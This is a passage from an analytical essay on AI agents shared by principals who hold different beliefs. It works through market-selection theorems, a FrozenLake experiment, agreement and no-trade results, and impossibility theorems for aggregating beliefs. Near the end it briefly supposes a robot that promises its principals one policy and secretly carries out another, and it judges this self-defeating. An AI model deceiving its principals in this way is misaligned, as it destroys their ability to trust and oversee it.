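The practical effect depends on what the robot controls. If it also divides a cake every day, and Alice and Bob each sum their utility across days, it gives Alice the whole cake whenever her weight is more than twice Bob's. On an average run, her weight passes that threshold after 35 tosses. Bob then gets nothing unless later tosses bring his weight back to at least half of hers, even though his forecast is off by only ten percentage points.

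The principal who gains weight can also be wrong. The siblings in the earlier example gave house prices an 80% and a 40% chance of rising in any quarter. If the true chance is 60%, both are off by 20 percentage points, but their relative entropies are about 0.105 and 0.081, so weight drifts toward the sibling who said 40%. The other sibling is penalized more for giving only a 20% chance to falling prices, which happen 40% of the time. The average of the two forecasts would have been exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the same problem in models of markets, where selecting the most accurate person loses any accuracy that might come from balancing opposite errors.

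### The same result in markets

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets move wealth toward people with accurate beliefs. According to *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000), Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that when everyone follows the same savings rule, the most prosperous traders need not be the ones who predict best. Sandroni studied an economy in which some traders have correct beliefs and found that, among equally patient traders, only those with correct beliefs survive, in the sense that their consumption does not dwindle to zero.

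In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that if total resources stay within fixed bounds, discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in any Pareto-optimal allocation. The result covers both complete markets, where people can bet on any event, and an agent that divides resources without a market, because both produce Pareto-optimal outcomes.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, derive the result from a condition that every Pareto-optimal division must meet. In the notation used so far, the product

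w*ⱼ* β*ⱼ*ᵗ L*ⱼ* u*ⱼ*′(c*ⱼ*)

is the same for every person *j* at every date *t*. Here β*ⱼ* is the discount factor, L*ⱼ* is the likelihood, and u*ⱼ*′(c*ⱼ*) is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more consumption. If the product were larger for Alice than for Bob, the agent could raise the weighted sum by moving a little consumption from him to her. When both are equally patient, the discount factors cancel and leave Critch's effective weights. As Bob's weight falls, his marginal utility has to rise to compensate, so he must consume less.

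The shape of the utility functions affects how much less Bob consumes. If marginal utility is 1/c, as it is with logarithmic utility, consumption is proportional to the effective weights, and at 7.5 to 1 Bob has about 12% of the total. If marginal utility is 1/c², he has about 27% at the same weights. In both cases his share tends to zero over time. It shrinks gradually, rather than dropping abruptly to nothing as in the cake example, because Blume and Easley assume that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

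People who differ in patience as well as beliefs can be compared by the survival index:

survival index = log β − D(*p*, *q*).

Blume and Easley prove that, with probability one, consumption goes to zero for anyone whose index is below the highest in the group. By the law of large numbers, the log of the ratio between two people's marginal utilities, divided by the number of periods, converges to the difference between their indices. Since resources are bounded, the marginal utility of the person with the higher index can't fall to zero, so the other person's must go to infinity.

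Suppose again that the true chance of heads is 0.6, and that Bob is now much more patient than Alice.

| | Discount factor | Belief | log β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, impatient and right | 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Bob, patient and wrong | 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |

Bob survives and Alice vanishes. Her better forecasts gain her influence at every toss, but she loses more by trading later consumption for earlier consumption. She would need a discount factor above 0.970 to outlast him. So when principals differ in patience, the one with the worse forecasts may well have the most influence late in the agent's life.

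Ties don't produce a stable compromise either. Suppose a coin is fair and Alice and Bob are equally patient, but Alice puts the probability of heads at 0.6 and Bob puts it at 0.4. Each head multiplies the ratio of their weights by 1.5 in her favour, and each tail multiplies it by 1.5 in his. If they start with equal weights, an ordinary result of 55 heads in 100 tosses puts her ahead by about 58 to 1. The log of the ratio follows a random walk with no drift, and Blume and Easley show that each of the two comes arbitrarily close to holding all the weight infinitely often. In their draft *The Market Organism* (2006), they also prove that with four or more possible observations, a person tied for the highest index can still see their weight shrink towards zero if their beliefs lie, in a precise sense, in the middle of the others', and that this can happen even when those beliefs are exactly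 right.

### Principals who learn

So far Bob has kept the same forecast however the coin landed. Suppose instead that he starts by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates by Bayes' rule. Alice still knows that the chance is 0.6.

| Tosses, 60% of them heads | Alice's lead over a Bob who always says 0.5 | Alice's lead over a Bob who learns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |
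| 10,000 | About 10⁸⁷ to 1 | 81 to 1 |

After 100 tosses, learning hasn't helped Bob, because he spent the early tosses finding out what Alice already knew. After 10,000, it has helped him a great deal. When he learns, Alice's lead over him grows only with the square root of the number of tosses.

Blume and Easley's survey gives the general rule. If a learner has to estimate *d* unknown parameters, and the truth is among the models the learner considers, the log of the learner's shortfall against someone who knows the truth grows roughly like (*d*/2) log *t*. So of two equally patient learners, the one with more parameters to estimate eventually vanishes, even though both learn the truth. Principals who keep an open mind therefore lose out, but slowly enough that many agents will have finished their work before it matters.

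The gaps are also small enough that the choice of accuracy measure matters. Massari warns in *Market selection in large economies* (2019) that Blume and Easley's measure can give wrong results for differences of this size, and refers to his earlier *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013). The table avoids this problem by comparing the likelihoods directly.

Even a little doubt about their own model can protect a principal. If Bob gives a 10% chance to Alice's model of the coin and 90% to his own, the probability he assigns to any record of tosses is at least a tenth of the probability she assigns. If they start with equal weights, her weight can therefore never exceed ten times his.

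### Where accuracy fails to win

The survival result requires that people can make all the bets they want. Blume and Easley construct an incomplete market where people can't. Two people can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, but the other always expects it to triple, so he saves more. The accurate person's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 40% after one period and to under 2% after ten. She would bet against his forecast if the market allowed it. The principals of a shared agent are in a similar position if its policy cannot depend on the events they disagree about.

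Sustained growth in total resources can also reverse the result, because a Pareto-optimal division gives more of the increase to people whose marginal utility falls slowly as they get richer. Suppose resources grow by 2% a period, Alice and Bob are equally patient, and Alice is right about the coin. If her marginal utility is 1/c³ and his is 1/c, Blume and Easley's formula for this case lowers her index by about 0.040 relative to his. Bob's error lowers his index by only 0.020, so his share of resources approaches 100% in the long run.

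Massari found a stranger exception, in which a group with correct beliefs loses to a group in which everyone is wrong. An urn starts with one red and one white ball, and after every draw the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. The skilled traders see the urn before each draw, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader has a fixed opinion about the chance of red, and together these opinions cover every value between 0 and 1. The share of red draws eventually settles near a value nobody could have predicted, but a few unskilled traders happen to have believed in that value from the start. If marginal utility falls slowly enough with consumption, the unskilled traders also save more as a group, because each expects high returns in the future he thinks likely, and the skilled traders vanish.

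This exception requires an unlimited variety of beliefs. Massari notes that with finitely many types of trader, the probability that any unskilled one gets so lucky is zero, so the exception doesn't apply to a married couple or a board of trustees. An agent that served millions of people might resemble the economy he models for a long time, but his theorem doesn't cover that case.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

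Desai and colleagues watched the weights shift in a small simulation. They added a second goal to FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a grid of icy squares to reach a goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The agent can always see where it is.

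They computed the policy by point-based value iteration, which approximates the best policy by working it out at a limited number of belief states, here 331. Then they put the agent in a world where it never slipped. It first headed for goal 2. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each one multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25. After eight such moves, the ratio had grown almost sixfold. At the ninth frame, the agent turned away from goal 2 and headed for goal 1.

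In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given a failed move a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight dropped to zero and could never recover, and the agent went to goal 2. If Principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, the failed move would have cut the weight ratio by a factor of 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect as the agent proceeded. For every situation the agent passed through, they averaged the rewards from 100 simulations of a world that worked the way that principal believed. In the world without slipping, Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until frame 9, then fell sharply as the agent changed course. In the slippery world, Principal 1's expected reward dropped steeply after the first move.

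In the experiment, the true world always matched one principal's model exactly, and the behaviour comes from individual runs on one small grid. The results therefore show that an agent can carry out the rule, but not how disappointed principals would react.

### The incentive to leave

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that parties who no longer expect much from the agent "may be tempted to end cooperation". They measure how far the loser's expectations fall, but they neither model the loser's response nor propose a remedy.

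A losing principal may be slow to notice the problem. After 100 tosses Bob is behind by 7.5 to 1, but if he still thinks the coin is fair, he attributes the extra heads to luck. He expects the log of the ratio to move back in his favour by about 0.020 per toss, so that another 100 tosses would bring him roughly level. He therefore has a reason to stay as long as plenty of tosses remain, but not if the tosses are about to stop or the record persuades him that he was wrong from the start.

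*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes the same complacency in a simulated economy. Two people share a constant total income of 1. Each period, one of them, chosen at random, receives two thirds of it and the other receives one third. They can bet freely on the outcome. The true odds are even, but one person thinks he has a 55% chance of drawing the low income. Along an average path, his consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods, which is almost exactly the decline that the weight formula gives. He also runs up debts worth about three years of average income. Throughout, he blames his losses on bad luck and expects to end up with everything.

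The principal whose predictions prove wrong suffers a loss equivalent to a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption, compared with an economy in which both people know the true odds. So the person with the most to gain from leaving may be the one who least wants to, which makes the arrangement more stable but hardly fairer.

### What a floor would cost

Guaranteeing every principal a minimum effective weight works poorly as a safeguard in the cake example. With a minimum below one third, the robot still gives the winner the whole cake, and with a minimum above one third, it halves every cake, which cancels the bet.

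It is better to guarantee the loser some amount of utility. Return to the original bet, with 90% beliefs and equal weights, and suppose that whoever is wrong about the colour must still get an expected utility of at least *f*, where *f* is between 0 and 20. The robot can do this most cheaply by sometimes halving the cake and sometimes giving the winner all of it, which leaves the winner with 30 − *f*/2. Beforehand, each person then expects

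0.9(30 − *f*/2) + 0.1*f* = 27 − 0.35*f*.

Each unit guaranteed to the loser reduces the amount Alice and Bob each expect in advance by 0.35 units, so with a guarantee of 12 units, each expects 22.8 instead of 27.

The formula also shows how the freedom to leave limits what the robot can offer. If either principal could leave with something worth 12 after seeing the colour, an even-handed robot could offer them at most 22.8 each. Even this assumes that the loser stays for the robot's random choice and accepts the result.

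Modest floors on the loser's share reduce the bet's value less when the robot can divide the cake in any proportion and people get diminishing utility from more cake. With logarithmic utility, the bet gives the winner 90% of the cake and the loser 10%. Before the outcome is known, each person values this bet as much as a guaranteed 72% of the cake. Raising the loser's share to 20% lowers that figure only to 70%, while raising it to 30% lowers the figure to 64%.

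Blume and colleagues tested comparable safeguards in their economy. A debt limit caps a person's total losses, while a tax on trades only slows them. They also tried allowing only plain loans, which rules out betting on particular outcomes. For each arrangement, they looked for the beliefs between 45% and 55% that left somebody worst off, judged by the true odds. The table converts their results into the constant consumption that would be equally good. If both people knew the odds were even, each would have 0.5.

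| Arrangement | Worst case if the true odds are even | Worst case if the true chance may lie anywhere from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted betting | 0.468 | 0.393 |
| Tax on trades, with a loose debt limit | 0.481 | 0.448 |
| Debt limit of two years' average income | 0.480 | 0.471 |
| Plain loans only | 0.497 | 0.480 |

Every restriction improves the worst case. But allowing only plain loans also prevents people from insuring against a low income. With even odds, unrestricted trade would do better if nobody's beliefs could be off by more than about one point. The figures come from a stylised model, and Blume and colleagues say serious policy proposals would need a more realistic one.

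These restrictions waste possible gains, as judged by the principals' own beliefs beforehand. Blume and colleagues prove that if two people give different probabilities to some course of events, no division that gives something to both can be Pareto-optimal both by their own beliefs and by the true probabilities, whatever those are. They also show that if everyone is equally patient, any division that gives something to everyone and is Pareto-optimal by the true probabilities must keep each person's consumption permanently above some positive level. An agent that follows Critch's rule cannot meet this condition, because it lets the less accurate person's consumption fall toward zero.

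Cancelling a bet does not always help both people. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility put the chance of some event at 0.6 and 0.4, and divide a cake accordingly. Judged by the true probabilities, both would be better off with equal halves only if the true chance is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, the person with the more accurate estimate gains from the bet. Blume and colleagues compare worst cases because they assume that whoever designs the arrangement knows no more about the true chance than the people betting on it.

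## What if the principals could pool their information, or the agent knows better than they do?

Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake appeals to both only if neither learns anything from the other's willingness to make it. Whether that is plausible depends on why they disagree. If they have seen different evidence, sharing it can end the disagreement and remove the robot's reason to shift their weights, but this won't help if they would disagree whatever evidence they shared. If the robot knows more than either of them, Critch's formula leaves out that extra knowledge, because it contains only the principals' own models.

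### Different evidence and different priors

By the principals' "priors", Critch and Russell mean whatever the principals believe when they commission the agent. Economists who study disagreement usually mean the probabilities a person would assign before seeing any evidence, which we will call original priors.

Suppose Alice and Bob start by giving red and green equal chances. Each then runs a private test that gets the colour right 90% of the time. Alice's test comes out red and Bob's comes out green, so she is 90% sure of red and he is 90% sure of green, as in the original example. If they share their results, the two tests cancel and both go back to 50%. At those odds, the bet is worth 15 to each and halving the cake is worth 20. So if they commission the betting robot without sharing their results, each gives up 5 units, judged by their combined information.

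Now suppose neither has run a test, and Alice has always thought red more likely while Bob has always thought green more likely. They have no evidence to share, so the bet is still worth 27 to each of them by their own beliefs.

A result in Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) helps to tell the two cases apart. If Alice shares an original prior with Bob and tells him her probability, she should expect his next figure to equal hers on average. In the example with tests, Alice thinks there is an 82% chance that Bob's test also came out red and an 18% chance that it came out green. When he hears her probability, he will move to about 99% if his test was red and to 50% if it was green, which averages to her own 90%. Few people enter an argument expecting the other person's probability to match theirs on average afterward, so most people who argue either don't share a prior or don't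 trust each other's reasoning.

Whether rational people can have different original priors is disputed. Harsanyi argued in 1968 that they can't, because people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson adds that if someone attributes the difference to an influence such as a teacher or a career, that influence is just another thing that happened to a person who started out like everyone else. The difference would ultimately have to come from genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that other genes would have reversed. This is a good reason for Alice to hold her prior less firmly, but it doesn't determine which prior she should adopt instead, and Bob may respond to the same argument by adopting a different one.

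### How exchanging probabilities leads to agreement

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates the condition with four equally likely states, which can stand for four bakeries. The cake in fact comes from bakery 1.

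| Bakery | Cake | What Alice would know | What Bob would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | It is 1 or 2 | It is not 4 |
| 2 | Green | It is 1 or 2 | It is not 4 |
| 3 | Green | It is 3 or 4 | It is not 4 |
| 4 | Red | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 |

Alice puts the chance of red at 1/2, and Bob, who can't rule out bakeries 1, 2 and 3, puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure without being told. They still disagree, because the figures are not common knowledge. Bob thinks the cake might come from bakery 3, in which case Alice wouldn't know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1.

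Now Alice and Bob take turns stating their probabilities. Alice says 1/2, but Bob learns nothing from this, because she would say so whichever of the four bakeries the cake came from. Bob says 1/3, so Alice learns that the cake isn't from bakery 4. She says 1/2 again, and Bob learns that it is from bakery 1 or 2, because if she had known only that it was from 3 or 4, she would now be certain of 3 and would have said 0. Bob then says 1/2 as well.

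The proof of Aumann's theorem is an averaging argument. The smallest set of states that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the truth divides exactly into groups of states that Alice can't tell apart. If her probability of red is common knowledge, it is the same in every group, say *q*₁, so the average over the whole set is also *q*₁. The set also divides exactly into groups that Bob can't tell apart, so if his probability is common knowledge too, the same argument gives *q*₂ for the whole set. With a shared prior, the set has only one probability of red, so *q*₁ = *q*₂. Without a shared prior, this last step fails, and Alice and Bob can disagree openly and indefinitely.

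Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that, with finitely many states, an exchange like the one about the bakeries always ends in agreement. They also showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before one of them suddenly changes theirs. The figure they agree on may differ from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence directly. Suppose a baker tosses two fair coins and makes a red cake if they match. Alice has seen one coin and Bob the other. Both put the chance of a red cake at 50%, and neither learns anything from the other's figure, although together they could work out the colour for certain. Such cases are rare, in that almost any small change to the prior removes them. If Bob's coin is slightly biased, Alice's figure depends on how her coin landed, so Bob can infer what she saw.

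These results make it hard to verify the weight-shifting theorem's assumption that the principals' disagreement persists after discussion. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that any finite series of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational exchange between people with a common prior, provided that once someone claims certainty, every later figure is the same. One of their examples runs 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. A lawyer who has watched two siblings repeat their forecasts all afternoon therefore can't conclude from the figures alone that their priors differ. It would be better to ask what evidence each of them has.

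### What an offer to bet reveals

People who bet exchange information even if they never state a probability. In the example with tests, Bob would accept the bet only if his test came out green, so when he agrees to the betting robot, Alice can infer that it did. Her probability of red then falls from 90% to 50%. She prefers the bet only if that probability is above two thirds, so she withdraws, and Bob withdraws for the same reason.

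Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version, now known as the no-trade theorem, in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose risk-averse traders share a prior and reach a Pareto-optimal arrangement before any of them receives private information. If it later becomes common knowledge that all of them are willing to make some further trade, none of them can strictly gain from it. Otherwise they could have planned in advance to make that trade in exactly those circumstances. The plan would have been an improvement by their shared prior, so the original arrangement would not have been Pareto-optimal.

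In the cake example, betting produces 30 units of utility in total whatever the colour, and halving produces 40. If Alice and Bob average over the same possibilities with the same probabilities, their expected utilities from the bet must sum to 30, so they can't both expect more than 20.

The theorem rules out only bets that people make purely because they disagree. People can still gain from trading for other reasons. If Alice enjoyed only red cake, both she and Bob could gain from giving her the red ones, and people with uncertain incomes can gain from insuring each other. But the robot's bet rests purely on disagreement. So if Alice and Bob still want the betting robot when each knows that the other wants it, they must have different original priors, or at least one of them must doubt the other's reasoning. Aumann noted that even people who respect each other's judgement may suspect each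 other of systematic bias.

A principal with good private evidence may prefer not to share it. Suppose Alice's prior makes her 90% sure the cake is red, but Bob has secretly looked and knows it is green. If he says nothing and the robot carries out the bet, he gets 30. If he tells her and she believes him, they halve the cake and he gets 20. Critch and Russell suggest that future methods might let principals trade information for a change in their weights, but they don't develop such a method.

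### How long agreement takes

Even people with a common prior might need an impractically long conversation to agree. Aaronson expected to find this and proved nearly the opposite. Suppose two people take turns announcing their expectation of some quantity between 0 and 1. They will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. To come within 10 percentage points of each other nine times out of ten, they need at most 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows.

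The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate over all states in the shared prior. As long as there is at least a δ chance that the speaker's and listener's estimates differ by more than ε, each message raises this average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low" give a bound of the same order, although Aaronson's proven constant is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce. For *N* people who can message each other only along a network, the number of messages grows like *N* *d*²/(δε²), where *d* is the greatest number of steps between any two of them.

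Reaching agreement takes much more computation than communication. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he calls impractical. The probability 1 − δ is calculated from the shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the two may fail to agree much more often than they expect.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends the analysis to *N* people or machines that must agree on *M* objectives, each defined over at most *D* possible states, without assuming a common prior. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

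*M* *N*² log(1/ε)

bits. Nayebi also gives a procedure that is meant to succeed after a number of messages of order

*M* *N*² *D* + *M*³ *N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

Going from two participants to ten multiplies the second term by about 78,000. The first term can be even worse, since thirty yes-or-no facts make about a billion states.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should seek agreement on a short list. The lower bound alone supports this only for very large groups or very long lists. With 1,000 objectives, 100 people and an accuracy of 1%, the bound is about 66 million bits, ignoring the constant, which is roughly a long essay's worth of text from each person. The construction behind the bound, set out in full in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), gives everyone a common prior. The number of people and objectives is therefore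 enough to require this many bits, even without any deeper disagreement. Nayebi also gives a stronger bound for methods in which people first construct a common prior and each bit changes their beliefs by a limited factor. In that bound, the number of bits also grows with *D* multiplied by the distance between the original priors.

But the procedure can't reconcile every pair of priors. If Alice and Bob have no private evidence about the cake, her 90% and his 10% for red carry no information about its colour, and they can repeat those figures forever. Nayebi's proof relies on messages ruling out states until everyone's beliefs fit some common prior, and here no message rules anything out. So the guarantee seems to need a further condition, for example that the participants together hold enough evidence to settle the question, or that they are willing to adopt a prior that isn't their own.

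People can also agree quickly on a poor decision. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two people who want the same outcome and know how their observations are related. It constructs problems in which ten well-chosen bits of communication would be enough for a perfect decision, yet the two people agree on an action at once and get a utility of about 0.03 out of a maximum of 1. Waiting until the agreement is sure to last can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of things each person might have observed, even though either could report one of a million possible observations in 20 bits.

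Bedaywi and colleagues therefore design the exchange around the decision. Whenever a short and useful exchange exists, their algorithm finds one that is nearly as useful. The length of that exchange doesn't depend on how many things people might have observed, but it can be exponentially longer than the best one. The siblings could use such a method to estimate house prices if both wanted an accurate estimate, but it doesn't protect against a sibling who gains from misleading the other.

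### When the agent knows better

An agent that follows Critch's rule learns from its observations only through the principals' models, so it can't use any better model it has of how the world works. Suppose a trustee knows from long experience that house prices rise in 60% of quarters, while the siblings' fixed models give 80% and 40%. As the quarters pass, the trustee shifts weight between the siblings, but never uses the 60% figure to evaluate a sale.

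Pitis remarks that the kind of bargain Desai and colleagues construct is "socially suboptimal" when the agent has better information than its principals. The cake example supports this. Suppose the robot knows from the bakery's records that red and green are equally likely. At even odds the bet is worth 15 to each and halving is worth 20, so the robot carries out a policy it knows is worse for both. At any other odds short of certainty, the bet is also worse for both than some alternative. At a 90% chance of red, for example, a robot that ignores the colour can do better for Alice without making Bob worse off.

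Pitis suggests trying to unify the probabilities and leaves the details to future work. He also mentions that Harsanyi's shared probabilities could be justified by attributing to each principal the "ideal" preferences they would have if they used the agent's probabilities. Critch and Russell argue for using the principals' own beliefs, because people rely on those beliefs when they choose whether to share an agent at all.

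### Telling, overriding or deferring

Suppose again that the robot knows the odds are even, while Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of their own colour because they started with different priors.

| What the robot does | Policy | Worth to each by their beliefs when they sign | Worth to each at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps their models | Bet | 27 | 15 |
| Openly overrides them | Halve every cake | 20 | 20 |
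| Tells them first, and they believe it | Halve every cake | 20 | 20 |
| Tells them first, and they don't | Bet | 27 | 15 |

Telling them works best when they trust the robot, because they then get the better policy and also understand why it is better. They don't have to trust it completely. If each moves from 90% towards the robot's 50%, the bet loses its appeal once they reach two thirds, which is 7/12 of the way. Persuading them may take several rounds, though. In one of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's dialogues, a better-informed expert says 3/4 three times, and the other person answers 1/4 twice before agreeing.

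The principals won't always welcome the agent's information. If the robot knows that red has a 90% chance and convinces both Alice and Bob before they sign, it will halve the cake under equal weights. At the true odds, Bob's expected utility rises from 3 to 20 and Alice's falls from 27 to 20, so she would prefer that the robot had said nothing. An agent that serves both of them therefore can't treat disclosure as neutral, and they may need to agree beforehand on what it must reveal.

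A robot could also promise to bet and then secretly halve every cake. At even odds this leaves both with 20, but the first red cake exposes the deception, because Alice expected to get all of it. After that, neither has much reason to believe what the robot says.

The strength of Critch and Russell's argument depends on what the principals get if they refuse to share a robot. If Alice and Bob can each buy a small cake worth 22, they will agree to share a robot only if it bets. But if the odds are in fact even, that robot gives each of them 15 on average, so by agreeing to share it they do worse than if they had bought the small cakes.

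The argument is much stronger if refusal leads to something harmful. Suppose that without a shared robot they would race each other for the cake, and that the race would damage it so that winning is worth only 25. Each is 90% sure of winning when the chances are really even, so each values the race at 22.5, although it is really worth 12.5. If the robot insists on halving, they refuse it and race. The betting robot gets them 15 instead. Telling them the truth about the colour alone would also backfire, because they would then value sharing at only 20 and still value the race at 22.5.

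The robot can do better still by using its own knowledge to choose among the policies that Alice and Bob would accept. It could offer the bet with the earlier guarantee of 12 units to the loser. Alice and Bob each value this offer at 22.8 and still prefer it to the race. At even odds, it is worth 18 to each of them, compared with 15 for the plain bet. But both would rather have the plain bet, so the offer isn't Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs, and a robot that makes it partly gives up Critch's standard. The robot also has to be right about the odds, which Alice and Bob can't check before they sign.

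## Can one set of beliefs and one set of values stand for the whole group?

An agent that follows Critch's rule must keep a separate model of the world for each principal for as long as it runs. A designer might prefer an agent with one prior and one utility function. The natural way to build one is to average the principals' beliefs, average their utilities, and have the agent maximise expected utility using the two averages.

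In the original bet, Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of their own colour, and each values the bet at 27 and an equal split at 20. The averaged agent assigns red and green a probability of 0.5 each. Its averaged utility is 15 if either person gets the whole cake and 20 if they split it equally. It therefore values the bet at 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 15 and the split at 20, so it rejects the bet even though both principals prefer it.

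Unequal averages don't help. Suppose the agent gives red some probability *p* between 0 and 1 and has any utility function *u* that ignores the colour. It values the bet at

*p* *u*(all to Alice) + (1 − *p*) *u*(all to Bob).

The bet's expected utility is an average of the agent's utilities for feeding Alice and feeding Bob, so the bet can't be better than the better of those two options. The agent could still choose the bet if it valued feeding Alice and feeding Bob equally and didn't prefer halving to either. But if its utility is a weighted average of Alice's and Bob's, it values the two equally only when the weights are equal, and then it prefers halving.

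### The impossibility theorems

This failure is not peculiar to averages. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered every procedure that meets four conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all the members hold the same beliefs, so does the group.
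- The group's decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

They proved that under any such procedure one member dictates the group's beliefs.

The same trouble arises without the first two conditions, even if the agent's beliefs can depend on what the principals want. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed this for two people in 1989, and Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to larger groups. Mongin worked in Leonard Savage's framework, which takes no probabilities as given and infers both a person's beliefs and their utilities from their choices. He fixed one group of people and asked whether any agent that obeys Savage's axioms could also respect their shared preferences. If the principals' beliefs and utilities are different enough, in a sense explained below, the only agent that satisfies weak Pareto conditions is one that copies a single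 principal, and no agent satisfies strong Pareto.

### The proof for two principals

The proof is shorter if we assume, as Mongin does in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, that the agent can also hand out lotteries with known odds. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be Alice's and Bob's probabilities for the colour *s*, and let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be their utilities, which don't depend on the colour. We want an agent with one probability *p*₀ and one utility function *u*₀, which also doesn't depend on the colour.

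If the agent is indifferent whenever both principals are, the convexity argument behind Harsanyi's theorem applies, even though each expectation now uses different probabilities. For every policy π,

E₀[*u*₀; π] = a₁E₁[*u*₁; π] + a₂E₂[*u*₂; π] + b.

Set everyone's utility for throwing the cake away at zero, the agent's included, which makes b zero. Now consider a policy that produces some outcome *x* if the colour is *s* and throws the cake away otherwise. The equation becomes

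*p*₀(*s*)*u*₀(*x*) = a₁*p*₁(*s*)*u*₁(*x*) + a₂*p*₂(*s*)*u*₂(*x*).

A policy that produces *x* whatever the colour gives

*u*₀(*x*) = a₁*u*₁(*x*) + a₂*u*₂(*x*).

Multiply the second equation by *p*₀(*s*) and subtract the first:

a₁[*p*₀(*s*) − *p*₁(*s*)]*u*₁(*x*) + a₂[*p*₀(*s*) − *p*₂(*s*)]*u*₂(*x*) = 0.

This must hold for every colour and every outcome. If *x* is the outcome where Alice gets the whole cake, then *u*₁ is 30 and *u*₂ is 0, so either Alice's weight a₁ is zero or the agent shares her beliefs. If *x* is the outcome where Bob gets the whole cake, the same follows for him. Alice and Bob disagree, so the agent can share the beliefs of only one of them, and the other must have a weight of zero.

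The agent therefore adopts one person's beliefs and that person's values (or the exact opposite of those values, if Pareto indifference is the only condition). Strong Pareto rules out even a dictator, because it requires both weights to be positive.

The same algebra shows that one person must determine the agent's beliefs if, as Hylland and Zeckhauser require, beliefs and values are combined separately. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities stay fixed while their beliefs vary. Whenever the two disagree, the agent must copy the beliefs and values of one of them. But its values can't depend on anyone's beliefs, so it has to copy the same person every time.

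### Where a compromise is still possible

In the general two-person case, the proof needs utility functions that are not rescaled versions of each other. If Alice and Bob want exactly the same thing and measure it on the same scale, the agent can adopt their shared utility function and the belief

*p*₀ = (a₁*p*₁ + a₂*p*₂)/(a₁ + a₂).

This is linear pooling, a weighted arithmetic average of probabilities. So averaging works for beliefs if the principals share their values, and for utilities if they share their beliefs.

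The compromise is stranger when Alice and Bob have exactly opposed utilities, so that every gain to Alice is an equal loss to Bob. Suppose her weight is 0.95 and his is 0.05. The agent adopts Alice's utilities, and Bob's term enters the formula with a minus sign. The agent's probability of red is (0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1)/0.9, or about 94%, which is higher than Alice's own. Unless one of them has at least 90% of the weight, no single belief can represent the compromise, because the formula gives a "probability" above 1 or below 0, or no answer.

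With three or more principals, one set of beliefs and one set of values can sometimes stand for the group even when everyone's beliefs differ. Suppose Alice and Bob have a mother, Carol, whose utility is the sum of theirs. Alice gives red a 90% chance, Bob 70% and Carol 50%. If their weights are 1, 3 and 3, the agent can behave as one person who is 60% sure of red and has the utility function 4A + 6B, where A and B are Alice's and Bob's utilities.

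The effective weights still change when the robot sees the cake. For Alice, Bob and Carol, they are 0.9, 2.1 and 1.5 after a red cake, and 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5 after a green one. But Carol's weight counts towards both of her children, so the totals are 2.4 for Alice and 3.6 for Bob after red, and 1.6 and 2.4 after green. The ratio is 2 to 3 either way, so the robot never has to change its priorities between them. If any one of the three weights were different, the ratio would depend on the cake's colour. With equal weights, for instance, no single belief works.

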